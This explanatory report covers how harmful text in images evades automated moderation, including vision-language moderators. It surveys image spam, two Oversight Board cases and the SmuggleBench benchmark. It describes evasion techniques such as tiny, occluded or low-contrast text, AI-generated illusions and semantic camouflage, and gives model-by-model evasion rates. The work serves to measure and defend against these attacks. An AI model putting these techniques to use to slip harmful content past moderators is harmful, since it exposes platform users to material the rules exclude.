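# Adversarial attacks on image and text moderation: failures to read and failures to understand

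## How an automated moderator reads a post, and where it can fail

Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules and what to do with them. The largest video platforms receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day, far more than people could watch, so software called a moderation system makes the first decision on nearly every post and often the only one, with no human review.

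A moderation system can miss a harmful post because it fails to extract the harmful words or symbol from the file, or because it extracts them but fails to recognise what they mean. People who want to spread banned material have learned to cause both failures, which need different remedies. A sharper image can help a system extract the words, but if the system already has them and misses their meaning, it needs other help, such as a longer list of slang.

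Platforms are handing much of this work to large language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across Facebook and Instagram over the next few years and rely less on outside review companies. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are based on large language models. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, such models had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and Meta expected them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

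### From upload to verdict

When a post contains a photograph with words printed on it and a caption underneath, the software first decodes the compressed image file into a grid of coloured pixels. Content can be lost at this step. For example, Microsoft's moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, analyses only the first frame of an animated image.

Next the software usually shrinks the picture, because smaller images cost less to process. The safe size depends on the task. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* recommends 640 by 480 pixels for detecting explicit images but 1,024 by 768 for OCR (optical character recognition, which converts text in an image into characters), because telling characters apart takes more resolution. A platform that shrinks every upload once, to the smaller size, saves money but makes text in the image harder for OCR to read.

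The pixels then go to a vision encoder, an OCR program, or both. OCR produces an ordinary string of characters. A vision encoder is part of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The encoder turns pixels into the numbers that the language model works on. The later stages receive only the output of this step. They compare it with a policy, such as a rule against threats, and produce a score. The platform sets the threshold at which a score becomes a verdict. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, built a system of this kind for TikTok. The model answers a yes-or-no question about a video, and the software converts the probabilities of the two answers into the score.

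Some posts then go to a human reviewer. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as tiers, in which an automated moderator checks posts first and people review the ambiguous or low-confidence cases. This helps when the software's score is uncertain, but a good attack produces a low, confident score, so no reviewer opens the post unless a user reports it. Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was "highly confident" they broke no rules, which left reviewers free for likelier violations, according to a report carried by WYSU (2025), a US public radio station. A harmful post that the model confidently misjudges at this step skips human review.

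### Three designs

An image classifier with fixed categories assigns labels directly from an image's pixels. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a typical one, which rates the likelihood that an image belongs to each of five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) from "very unlikely" to "very likely". None of the categories is meant for hateful or threatening words, and the output doesn't show whether the software detected any words. Such a classifier can be excellent at detecting nudity but useless against a threat printed over a picture of a sunset. Classifiers with predefined labels still did most video moderation in 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, who found them reliable on explicit material and weak on anything implied.

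OCR followed by a text classifier handles the sentence on the sunset. *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance* (dybe, 2024), a Microsoft employee's post on the company's Azure blog, describes how its Purview compliance product extracts text from images in Teams chats and Exchange emails and runs it through the same checks as typed text. Previously, administrators' checks missed words inside images. An engineer can inspect the extracted text, but the classifier receives it without the picture, so a caption that is friendly over one photograph and cruel over another gets the same score both times. Microsoft's newer service analyses the OCR text, the image and the caption together, and returns a severity score for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It recognises at most 1,000 characters per image and drops the rest, so text can be lost because of a documented product limit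 as well as a weak model.

A vision-language model can do the whole job. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, August 2026) presents NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which takes text, an image and a policy written in ordinary prose, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". An operator changes the rules by rewriting the policy. NVIDIA built the model mainly to screen the inputs and outputs of AI applications, but the task is close to screening posts. The model can also write out its reasoning before the verdict, but this takes longer and did not consistently improve accuracy, so Singh and colleagues intend the direct verdict for uses where speed matters. With one request at a time, a direct verdict on an image with text took 76 milliseconds.

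Platforms combine designs to reduce costs. In TikTok's system, a router that needs little computing power compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos, filters out 97.5 percent of the traffic, and passes the rest to a vision-language model. In live tests, this combination raised the number of automatic enforcement actions by 41 percent and their precision, the share that were correct, by 19 percent. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar split at the delivery company DoorDash, where fast internal models handle the obvious cases and a language model scores the difficult ones.

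A harmful video unlike anything in the bank never reaches the stronger model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their offline test could not measure it because they drew its 50,000 videos from the router's output. Most research on evasion instead tests one model alone. The deployed system may be weaker than that model if a router discards the post first, or stronger if it also uses a second classifier or a history of complaints against the account.

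### How shrinking destroys small print

Suppose the upload is a square image 1,024 pixels on a side, with a line of text in letters 20 pixels tall, small but legible on a phone. Suppose also that the vision encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches 14 pixels on a side. Many open models of 2023 and 2024 had these dimensions. Then:

- The image shrinks by a factor of 336 / 1,024, or about 0.33.
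- It becomes 336 / 14 = 24 patches across and 24 down, 576 in all.
- A 20-pixel letter becomes about 6.6 pixels tall, less than half the height of a patch.

Each patch now covers about 43 by 43 pixels of the original, enough for two lines of such print, and the encoder has to describe all of it with one list of numbers. The shrinking has already blended thin strokes into the background, and once the difference between an E and a B is gone from the pixels, no later stage can recover it.

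Newer models accept higher resolutions. In an example from OpenAI, a 1,024-pixel square image keeps its full size and becomes 32 by 32 patches. A letter 20 pixels tall is still smaller than a patch, but it keeps all 20 rows of pixels. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives a limit of 30,000 patches per image, so GPT-5.6 rejects a 6,000-pixel square image at original detail. Anthropic's Claude models shrink an image until its longer edge is at most 1,568 pixels, or 2,576 on the high-resolution models.

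This fixes the example, but the problem remains. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,568 reduces 20-pixel letters to less than 8 pixels. The operator's settings also matter. OpenAI lets customers choose a level of detail that controls the resizing, and a platform with a large bill has a reason to choose a low one to save money.

The loss is measurable in ordinary OCR as well. The GDELT Project's *Using Thumbnail Montages To Optimize AI-Based OCR Speed & Costs* reports that for television news channels like CNN, shrinking high-definition frames to 500 by 500 pixels did not measurably reduce accuracy, but shrinking them to 400 by 400 did. On business channels crowded with text, accuracy already fell at 500 by 500, and it fell further on Taiwanese television. There is probably no single size that is safe for all posts.

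### Reading failure and interpretation failure

Imagine a platform that bans all mention of picnics, and a user who wants to post PICNIC AT NOON.

The user posts a landscape in which light and shade form the three words. People notice the words, but the system transcribes no text, treats the image as a wooded valley and allows it. This is a reading failure, meaning that the system does not recover the harmful text or symbol.

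Now suppose the user posts a clearly printed poem about the weather, and the first letters of its lines spell the same message. The system transcribes every line correctly but approves the poem. This is an interpretation failure because the system recovers the content but does not recognise its harmful meaning. The system could also be said to have failed to "read" the hidden words, but the definition depends on which stage failed, and every letter reached the interpretation stage.

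Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Making MLLMs Blind*, where they call the two failures perceptual blindness and reasoning blockade. In their model of moderation, a perception stage turns the image into an intermediate representation, and a reasoning stage classifies that as "safe" or "unsafe". They sort nine attack techniques by the stage each one breaks.

Failures to read are easier to tell apart from failures to understand in some systems than in others. When a system uses OCR and a text classifier, an engineer can check the transcript. A fixed-category classifier produces no transcript. With a vision-language model, researchers have to ask for one, and the same language model writes both the transcript and the verdict. If a word is missing, the encoder may have lost it or the language model may have left it out.

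Meta and the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, disagree about how well deployed systems now interpret what they recover. Meta says its newer systems adapt to code words, emoji meanings and slang, including those of niche subcultures. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) replied that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and asked Meta to publish its test results. The Board has since announced research towards guidance for the whole industry in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Unless Meta publishes its test results, outsiders have only its claims and academic tests of other models.

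### What the attacker has to achieve

An attacker needs a post that the system will pass and people will still understand. Meeting only one of these constraints is easy, since a blank image passes and people can understand a plainly printed threat. Meeting both is harder, because the attacker must exploit a gap between what people perceive and what the software recovers from the post.

An image that nobody can decipher spreads no message, so an attack must be tested on human readers to show that it works. Li and colleagues kept only images whose content at least two of three annotators could make out, and Yang and colleagues ran user studies. The attacker needs no special access; Yang and colleagues assume someone who has an ordinary account, knows nothing about the system's internals, and learns only from its decisions.

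In moderation evasion, the model outputs only the word "safe", and the harm comes from the post that then reaches other people. A jailbreak instead aims to make the model itself produce harmful output, such as instructions for making drugs. A model that refuses every dangerous request may therefore still be easy to evade as a moderator, so its resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence of how well it moderates. A few attacks target the verdict itself or exploit differences in how programs display a file, and these cause neither a reading failure nor an interpretation failure.

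### The measures

Four measures recur in the research:

- The evasion rate is the share of harmful test items that a system passes as safe. Many papers call it the attack success rate.
- The text extraction rate is the share of test items whose hidden text appears in the model's transcription.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a system wrongly flags.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on harmful items and the accuracy on harmless ones.

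Evasion and extraction rates together help to locate a failure. When evasion is high, low extraction suggests that the model failed to read the text, while high extraction suggests that it read the text but failed to understand it. This inference is uncertain because the two rates need not describe the same items. If a model extracts the text from 60 percent of items and passes 80 percent as safe, as few as 40 percent could be both extracted and passed. Extraction rates also depend on the scoring rule. Li and colleagues count an item as extracted when every character of the harmful text occurs somewhere in the model's response. Taken literally, that rule ignores the order of the characters, so a long transcription can meet it by accident.

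An evasion rate means little without a false positive rate, since a system that flags every post has an evasion rate of zero. Such a system has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, the same as one that passes every post.

On real traffic the problem is sharper, because harmful posts are rare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent. Take a million posts, 1,500 of them harmful, and a detector with an evasion rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent. It catches 1,350 harmful posts and flags about 30,000 harmless ones, some 22 mistakes for every correct flag. (Meta's prevalence counts views and not posts, so the sum is rough.)

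Three percent is a realistic false positive rate, since it is the average that Singh and colleagues measured for Nemotron on harmless charts, diagrams and documents, with documents the main source of error. Meta, for comparison, reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. With hundreds of billions of pieces of content, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. A defence that lowers evasion but adds a few percentage points of false positives may be worth using to screen posts for human reviewers, if there are enough of them, but it would be hard to justify using it alone to decide what stays up.

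## Image spam and two Meta Oversight Board decisions: both failures in deployed systems

Spammers deliberately caused reading failures long before platforms used language models for moderation. In the mid-2000s, email filters judged a message partly by its words, using keyword lists and statistical classifiers trained on earlier spam. Spammers responded by putting the advertisement, such as a stock tip, in an attached picture, which most email programs displayed automatically. The filters couldn't read the words in the picture, so they could analyze only the text in the body of the email, which spammers filled with bogus or random words to mislead the classifier.

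Image spam spread quickly. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) found attached images in 4 percent of the roughly 21,000 spam emails they received between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25 percent of those that arrived between April and August 2006. These emails came from the mailboxes of three researchers in Cagliari, but the share also rose in a public archive of donated spam, from 9 percent in 2005 to 17 percent in the first half of 2006.

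They treated the words in a picture as the same message in a different coding, so they extracted them with OCR and gave them to a text classifier together with the subject line and body. At the time they knew of no spammers who obscured the text in their pictures, but they expected some to start. By early 2007 some had. *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, by Roli, Fumera and Pillai, described spam designed to defeat OCR, including a picture from January 2007 that resembled a CAPTCHA, the distorted-text puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

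### What obscured text did to a working filter

*Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) measured how much this weakened SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and labels an email as spam if the total exceeds 5. Its OCR plug-in added 3 points if the text in a picture contained at least one word from a keyword list, so even a picture full of spam keywords could not get an email labeled as spam without points from other rules.

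The researchers replaced only the attached pictures in 1,779 real spam emails with artificial ones. The plain version contained several of the listed keywords in a font that the OCR program read easily. They then obscured it in three ways they had seen in real spam, each at ten strengths: random colours in the letters and background, letters out of line over a patchwork of shapes, and thin lines cutting through the letters.

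To set the strengths, they measured the word error rate, the share of words that the OCR program got wrong, and stopped at a level where, in their judgement, people could still read the text. They don't report testing this with readers. The cause of a miss is unusually clear here because the plug-in only matched keywords against the OCR output. If a picture scored zero, OCR had read none of the listed keywords correctly, so the miss was a failure to read.

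The plug-in caught every plain picture. When the alterations were strongest, it caught none of the pictures with random colours or cut letters, but it still caught about 66 percent of those with misaligned letters. One readable keyword was enough to trigger it, which may be why misalignment worked less well.

Even when the OCR plug-in failed completely, SpamAssassin's best configuration, which combined a text classifier with Internet checks such as blacklists, still labelled between 75 and 90 percent of the emails as spam. The researchers also tested the emails with their original pictures, plus 253 emails that had more than one picture. On these, the best configuration caught 80.8 percent without the plug-in and 86.8 percent with it. The plug-in recognised about a quarter of the image spam, but other rules had already caught most of those emails.

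These numbers suggest that layered filters worked well against image spam and that OCR, at least in 2007, did not. They come from spam alone, so they don't include a false positive rate. They probably also overstate how well similar filters would work on a social platform. Bulk email comes with headers, links and a sending server that a filter can check against blacklists, but when an ordinary account with a clean history posts a picture, a moderation system has much less evidence beyond the picture itself.

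### Detecting the disguise

Around 13 percent of the real image spam still got through. For these emails, Biggio and colleagues wanted filters to look for noise as a sign that someone had obscured the text, whatever it said, rather than rely on better OCR alone. Roli and colleagues compared this to a guard who notices an intruder because of the camouflage.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, proposed two measurements. One responds to broken or merged characters, the other to specks and lines that interfere with the characters after software has converted the picture to pure black and white. A quantity from this work that later researchers reused is perimetric complexity:

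perimetric complexity = (length of the boundary between black and white)² / black area

A capital I drawn as a solid bar, 4 pixels wide and 20 tall, has a boundary of 48 pixels and an area of 80, so its complexity is 48² / 80, or 28.8. If three white lines, each one pixel thick, cut across the bar, they leave four pieces with a total boundary of 66 pixels and a total area of 68, and the complexity rises to about 64. A person still sees an I, but an OCR program may read four dashes. The filter doesn't need to read the letter, because it can treat the jump in complexity as a warning.

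The Cagliari group called its evaluation preliminary. Gargiulo and Sansone (2008), in *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image Spam*, tested a related detector on a larger public dataset. They computed perimetric complexity and several texture measures over the whole image. They also ran OCR and, because obscured text tends to come out as a jumble of symbols, measured how garbled the output was, for example by the ratio of special characters to normal ones. The detector was 97 percent accurate on 5,306 images, 3,298 of them spam, compared with 62 percent for labelling every image as spam.

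This result is weaker support for detecting the disguise than it seems, because an earlier classifier by Dredze and colleagues had reached 96 percent on the same pictures without trying to detect obscured text. It used visual content and features such as file format and size. Most of the spam in this collection was evidently easy to recognise by other means.

The detector could produce false positives, because a badly scanned letter also has broken characters and specks and produces a garbled transcript. Gargiulo and Sansone left such scans for future work, so their 97 percent result doesn't show whether the detector can distinguish them from spam. The same risk applies to newer models that have learned through fine-tuning to flag a suspicious visual style without reading the words.

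A spammer can also leave the text clean, and sometimes has to. For example, a phishing email that imitates a bank must look respectable. A detector of obscured text would miss it, but OCR can read it, so each method can catch spam that the other misses. Biggio and colleagues suggested combining them, and running OCR, which takes more computation, only on emails that lighter checks had not caught.

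Another defence relied on spammers' habit of designing one template and sending out many randomly altered versions of it. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (Wang, Josephson and colleagues, 2007) compared incoming pictures with spam that other filters had already caught, ignoring both the words and the disguise. TikTok's bank of known high-risk videos uses a similar idea. The method suits material that circulates in bulk but is useless against a picture that somebody makes and posts only once.

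### A health post that automation removed

There is less evidence about social platforms because the companies hold the data. But the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts, publishes detailed accounts of single mistakes, two of which involve text on images.

The Oversight Board decided *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* in January 2021, when Meta was still called Facebook. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture had a Portuguese title stating its purpose and eight photographs of symptoms with short labels, and the user added no further commentary. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples, which Facebook's rules generally banned but expressly allowed for breast cancer awareness. A machine learning classifier trained to identify nudity removed the post. Facebook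 restored it in early December, after the Board had selected the case.

The Board found that Facebook's automated systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the picture. Facebook put it differently: the automated process had failed to determine that the post had clear educational or medical purposes. The Board's wording suggests a reading failure and Facebook's an interpretation failure, but neither identifies the component that went wrong. Several explanations fit:

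- OCR missed the title.
- OCR extracted the title, but the next stage could not handle the Portuguese phrase.
- The nudity classifier decided from the pixels alone, and no text ever reached it.

Better OCR would fix only the first problem. If the classifier never received any text, even a perfect transcript would have changed nothing until engineers made the system use it in its decisions.

In this case the unread words made the picture acceptable, whereas in image spam they were the harmful part. A system that cannot read text on pictures will therefore both let harmful messages through and remove acceptable posts. A platform that makes its nudity classifier stricter to compensate will remove more posts like this one.

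### A cartoon that stayed up

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) concerns a post that Meta wrongly left up. In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a meme of Squidward, a character from the children's series SpongeBob SquarePants, with a speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The text disputed the number of victims and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz. On 12 October 2020 Meta changed its rules to ban Holocaust denial explicitly. Users reported the post four times before the change and twice after it.

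| Report or appeal | Handled by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three reports before the rule change | Automation | Assessed as non-violating, or closed automatically |
| One report before the change, reviewed 7 October 2020 | Human reviewer | Assessed as non-violating |
| One report after the change | Automation | Closed automatically |
| One report after the change, reviewed 25 May 2023 | Human reviewer | Assessed as non-violating |
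| Appeal against the May 2023 decision | Automation | Closed automatically |

The automatic closures came from a policy that Meta introduced at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had fewer reviewers. Software closed some reports to reduce the queue and kept potentially "high-risk" ones open. The policy was still in force in May 2023. Meta removed the post only after the Board took the case.

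The record does not show six failures by software to understand a meme. Meta told the Board that before October 2020 it would not have removed a post for Holocaust denial alone, but the Board disagreed because the older rules already banned mocking the victims of hate crimes. The only assessment that both Meta and the Board call wrong is the one from May 2023, which a person made. After the rule change, automation closed one report and one appeal without assessing the post.

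So the case is weak evidence about what Meta's software could read or understand. The human reviewer presumably read the speech bubble, which was in plain English, but either missed its meaning or did not apply the new rule. That resembles an interpretation failure. Nobody can check this because Meta does not require such reviewers to record why they leave a post up.

An assessment that the Oversight Board commissioned for the case provides better evidence of deliberate evasion. It covered public posts on Meta's platforms and relied mainly on CrowdTangle, a social media research tool. It found that the use of terms such as "Holohoax" had declined markedly since October 2020, but that determined users were replacing vowels with symbols, or using memes and cartoons to imply what they avoided stating outright. It added that people often use children's cartoon characters to bypass moderation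 and reach a younger audience. The decline in explicit terms may mean that Meta was removing them or that users had switched to disguised ones, and a count of the terms can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Two errors and no rate

Both of the Board's cases were ordinary moderation errors, not attacks. The Brazilian user, whose post was wrongly removed, had nothing to hide, and the Squidward post made its claims in ordinary English. The cases show that such errors happened on a large platform and that the available appeals did not correct them, but they provide almost no evidence of how often this happened.

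A user has to exhaust Meta's own appeals before the Board can take a case, and the Board selects cases partly for the issues they raise, so its cases are not a random sample. It took the Holocaust case to examine why content of this type escapes removal. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab’s comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, argued that the breast cancer removal was "not an isolated incident". They may well be right, but they were writing as critics of the nudity policy, and even a long list of similar removals would not give a rate without the number of posts the classifier judged.

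In the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals, and publish how many removals automation made under each rule and what proportion human reviewers later reversed. Such an audit would estimate the share of removals that were mistaken, but it could not find misses like the Squidward post, which was never removed. Finding those requires a sample of posts that stayed up.

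Meta also could not provide data when the Oversight Board asked how effective its systems were at removing Holocaust denial. Its reviewers labelled such posts only as "hate speech", so nobody could separate them from other hate speech. The Board judged that the problem could be solved, but that doing so would be expensive.

### What Meta changed

Facebook responded to the breast cancer recommendations on 25 February 2021, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, last updated in February 2025, records a commitment to keep investing in refining the systems that detect text on images. This commitment is hard to assess from outside without error rates from before and after the work.

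In the Holocaust case, the Board recommended that Meta measure the accuracy of its enforcement in more detail, including mistaken removals. Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* lists this recommendation as "Implementing in Part". Meta also committed to acting on identical content in the same context where technically and operationally possible. That can remove copies of the Squidward meme, but not a new cartoon with the same claims, which Meta's systems or reviewers would have to recognise separately.

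## SmuggleBench: measuring both failures in one test

The Oversight Board's cases did not include an error rate, and nobody outside Meta could tell which component had failed. A benchmark can help with both problems, at least for models that outsiders can query. SmuggleBench, which Li and colleagues presented in April 2026, consists of 1,700 images that contain disguised harmful text. For each image, the researchers told a vision-language model to transcribe any text it could see and then label the image safe or unsafe. They can calculate an evasion rate from the labels, and the transcriptions give a clue to why the model missed harmful images.

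Every model tested on the full benchmark classified more than 84 percent of the images as safe. The explanation for those misses is less well supported, because it relies on a questionable measure of reading and on the researchers' predictions of which failure each kind of image would cause.

### Nine techniques from a million images

To base their categories on what people post, Li and colleagues gathered about a million web images that might contain smuggled text. One model converted each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking images, and a clustering algorithm used these lists to group the images. A second model wrote keywords for every image, and the words that were common in one cluster but rare elsewhere became that cluster's label. This produced hundreds of small clusters. Experts merged the ones that showed the same trick and discarded those unrelated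 to evasion, which left nine techniques.

The algorithm grouped images by appearance alone. The experts decided which stage of moderation each technique attacks, so the division into two groups is a prediction about why models will fail. They expected six techniques, with 1,400 images, to cause reading failures:

- **Tiny text** (200 images): the print is close to the smallest that the image's resolution can hold.
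- **Occluded text** (200): noise, grid lines or foreground objects cover part of the letters.
- **Low contrast** (200): the letters have almost the same colour as their background.
- **Handwriting** (200): the message is in an irregular, cursive or messy hand.
- **Artistic or distorted text** (200): warped or heavily stylised letters carry the message.
- **AI illusions** (400): an image generator has arranged a scene, such as a forest, so that its shapes form letters.

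They expected the other three, with 300 images, to cause interpretation failures:

- **Dense text masking** (100): the message sits somewhere in a mass of irrelevant text.
- **Semantic camouflage** (100): the message looks like part of an everyday object, such as a stamp or a receipt.
- **Visual puzzles** (100): fragments of the message appear in different parts of the picture, and the viewer has to put them together.

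The list has some independent support. *Xuanwu* (2026), which presents a moderation model for industrial use, tests text extraction on eight kinds of difficult image. These include small text, handwriting, warped text, visual noise and text fused into AI-generated pictures, all of which have close counterparts in SmuggleBench.

Software generated the low-contrast images and the illusions, 600 in all. The other 1,100 came from what Li and colleagues call adversarial communities on the web. Experts transcribed the harmful text in the web images and checked the known text of the generated ones. Three annotators then examined every image, and an image stayed in the benchmark only if at least two agreed on its text.

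This check may have been too lenient for the low-contrast images. In the appendix, Li and colleagues describe the text in these images as "imperceptible", which seems to conflict with the requirement that people can read it. They also give no accuracy figure for human readers to compare with the models' transcriptions.

### What the models passed

The full test covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba. Each cell of this table gives the evasion rate, then the text extraction rate, both in percent. The Qwen3-VL column shows the largest model, with 235 billion parameters.

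| Technique | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 98.0 / 18.2 | 80.0 / 40.2 | 90.0 / 25.1 |
| Occluded text | 98.9 / 9.7 | 82.9 / 22.7 | 89.5 / 19.6 |
| Low contrast | 99.5 / 4.0 | 96.0 / 5.5 | 96.0 / 6.5 |
| Handwriting | 95.4 / 15.8 | 60.8 / 44.4 | 73.0 / 33.7 |
| Artistic or distorted | 100.0 / 11.1 | 91.0 / 21.1 | 94.5 / 15.6 |
| AI illusions | 99.5 / 0.3 | 98.8 / 1.8 | 99.0 / 0.8 |
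| **Reading group, average** | 98.5 / 9.9 | 84.9 / 22.6 | 90.4 / 16.8 |
| Semantic camouflage | 99.0 / 58.0 | 87.0 / 72.0 | 94.0 / 69.0 |
| Dense text masking | 98.0 / 42.3 | 84.0 / 62.6 | 86.0 / 58.6 |
| Visual puzzles | 99.0 / 35.0 | 80.0 / 58.0 | 91.0 / 52.0 |
| **Interpretation group, average** | 98.7 / 45.1 | 83.7 / 64.2 | 90.3 / 59.9 |
| **All nine, average** | 98.6 / 21.6 | 84.5 / 36.5 | 90.4 / 31.1 |

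The averages weight every technique equally, although the illusions have four times as many images as the puzzles. Weighting every image equally instead would raise Gemini's evasion rate from 84.5 to about 86 percent and lower its extraction rate from 36.5 to about 28 percent.

The results broadly fit the experts' prediction. Models extracted far more text from the interpretation group than from the reading group, but still let most of it through. All of the models failed almost completely on the illusions. Handwriting was the easiest technique to catch, and Gemini flagged about 39 percent of it, while GPT-5 flagged under 5 percent.

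Model size made little difference. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 8 billion parameters, passed 91.9 percent of the images, and the two middle sizes passed 87.7 and 90.2 percent. A platform that ran the largest model instead of the smallest would use much more computing power for an improvement of 1.5 percentage points.

### More models, fewer images

An appendix extends the comparison to more models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 and Grok 4. The text gives the total as 28, but the results table lists 27. To save money, Li and colleagues tested them on a sample of about 10 percent of the benchmark. Overall evasion rates ranged from 82.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 83.2 percent was only slightly better than its predecessor's 85.7 percent.

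The sample is large enough to support the general finding, since the six models that were also run on the full test scored within four percentage points of their full results. But the rates for single techniques are close to useless. The rates for semantic camouflage are all multiples of one seventh, which implies a sample of seven images, so a single image changes a rate by 14 points. Gemini 3 Pro's 38.5 percent on handwriting, the best result in the table for any technique, probably means five images out of 13.

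The appendix compares ordinary Qwen3-VL models with "thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning before they answer. At all four sizes, the thinking version let through more harmful images, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The differences are small for a sample of this size, but they all go in the same direction and give no reason to expect longer reasoning alone to fix the problem. If the text in an image never reached the language model, the model has nothing harmful to reason about.

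### How many images did the models pass unread?

Li and colleagues cite Gemini's results on the interpretation group as an example of interpretation failure because both of its rates are high there. But the two rates may not count the same images, so they only set limits on how many images a model read and then passed.

Take 100 images. If a model passed P of them and extracted the text from E of them, then:

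- the number it passed without extracting the text is at least P − E, and at most the smaller of P and 100 − E
- the number it both extracted and passed is at least P + E − 100, and at most the smaller of P and E.

For GPT-5 in the interpretation group, P is 98.7 and E is 45.1. Even if GPT-5 passed every image whose text it extracted, at least 98.7 − 45.1 = 53.6 percent of images passed without GPT-5 extracting their text. The most that could have passed this way is 54.9 percent, the share whose text it failed to extract. The two limits are close because GPT-5 passed nearly every image.

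For Gemini, P is 83.7 percent and E is 64.2 percent, so the overlap is between 47.9 percent (83.7 + 64.2 − 100) and 64.2 percent.

| Model, interpretation group | Passed without extracting the text | Extracted the text and passed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.6 to 54.9% | 43.8 to 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5 to 35.8% | 47.9 to 64.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 30.4 to 40.1% | 50.2 to 59.9% |

The experts' "interpretation" label fits Gemini and Qwen3-VL, because more than half of their misses in this group involved text that they had extracted, by the benchmark's measure. It doesn't fit GPT-5, because most of its misses in the group were reading failures. The visual puzzles contribute most to this. GPT-5 let 99 percent of them through but extracted the text from only 35 percent, so it let at least 64 percent through unread. On semantic camouflage, most of its misses were failures to understand,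 with at least 57 percent of cases extracted and still let through.

This isn't too surprising, because the same technique can cause different failures in different models. A page of dense text causes a failure to understand only if the model transcribes the whole page and still misses the message. If the model stops after the first paragraph, it has failed to read, even though the print was clear.

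The puzzles also make it unclear what counts as reading, since a model might transcribe every fragment correctly without recognizing that they join up. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a later benchmark of Chinese text with altered characters, tests for failures at three points: reading the visible form, recovering the intended message, and judging it. The extra step would suit SmuggleBench's puzzles well. The two-stage scheme counts it as an interpretation failure whether a model fails to assemble the fragments or assembles them and misses the harm, though the two problems need different fixes.

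### Why "MILK" counts as "KILL"

These limits are only as reliable as the extraction rate, whose formula compares sets of characters and so ignores their order and how often each appears. "KILL" becomes {K, I, L}, and "MILK" becomes {M, I, L, K}, which contains all three letters, so a model that transcribed "KILL" as "MILK" would get credit for reading it.

Almost any paragraph of English contains most of the alphabet, so a model could score on the dense-text images by transcribing only the irrelevant text. This is the group where a high extraction rate is supposed to prove that the model read the message.

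Li and colleagues don't say in the appendix whether they applied the formula literally. They release the images only to approved researchers, which is sensible for this material but makes the scoring harder to check. The results suggest that accidental matches did not dominate the scores. If the scoring were literal and the text were in English, any model that transcribed a good part of the page should have scored close to 100 percent for extraction on the dense-text images, but the highest rate in the full test was 62.6 percent. Much of the text may be in Chinese, which has thousands of characters and so makes accidental matches rarer, or the researchers may have used a stricter check than the one they wrote down.

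Accidental matches would make the extraction rate too high. That would strengthen the conclusion about GPT-5, because the true share of unread images would be even larger than 53.6 percent. But it would weaken the conclusion about Gemini. If a tenth of the images were accidental matches, the minimum share that Gemini read and passed would drop from 47.9 to 37.9 percent.

The rule can also be too strict, since one missing character makes the whole image count as unread. In the appendix results, Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the text from none of the handwritten images but flagged 46 percent of them as unsafe. It may have read most of the words and missed a character or two, or it may have flagged the images as suspicious without reading much.

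*When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a better measure, scoring transcriptions by the number of single-character changes needed to correct them, relative to their length. A model that read "KILL" as "MILK" would have two of the four letters wrong, so it could score at most 50 out of 100. *ArmorOCR* (2026) also notes that SmuggleBench doesn't check where in the image a model found the text. Requiring a location would expose a model that had copied the right letters from the wrong part of a receipt.

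### The missing plain-text control

A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues report no control showing how often GPT-5 would let the same harmful words through if they appeared in large black letters on a white background. Their own numbers suggest that the rate is not close to zero.

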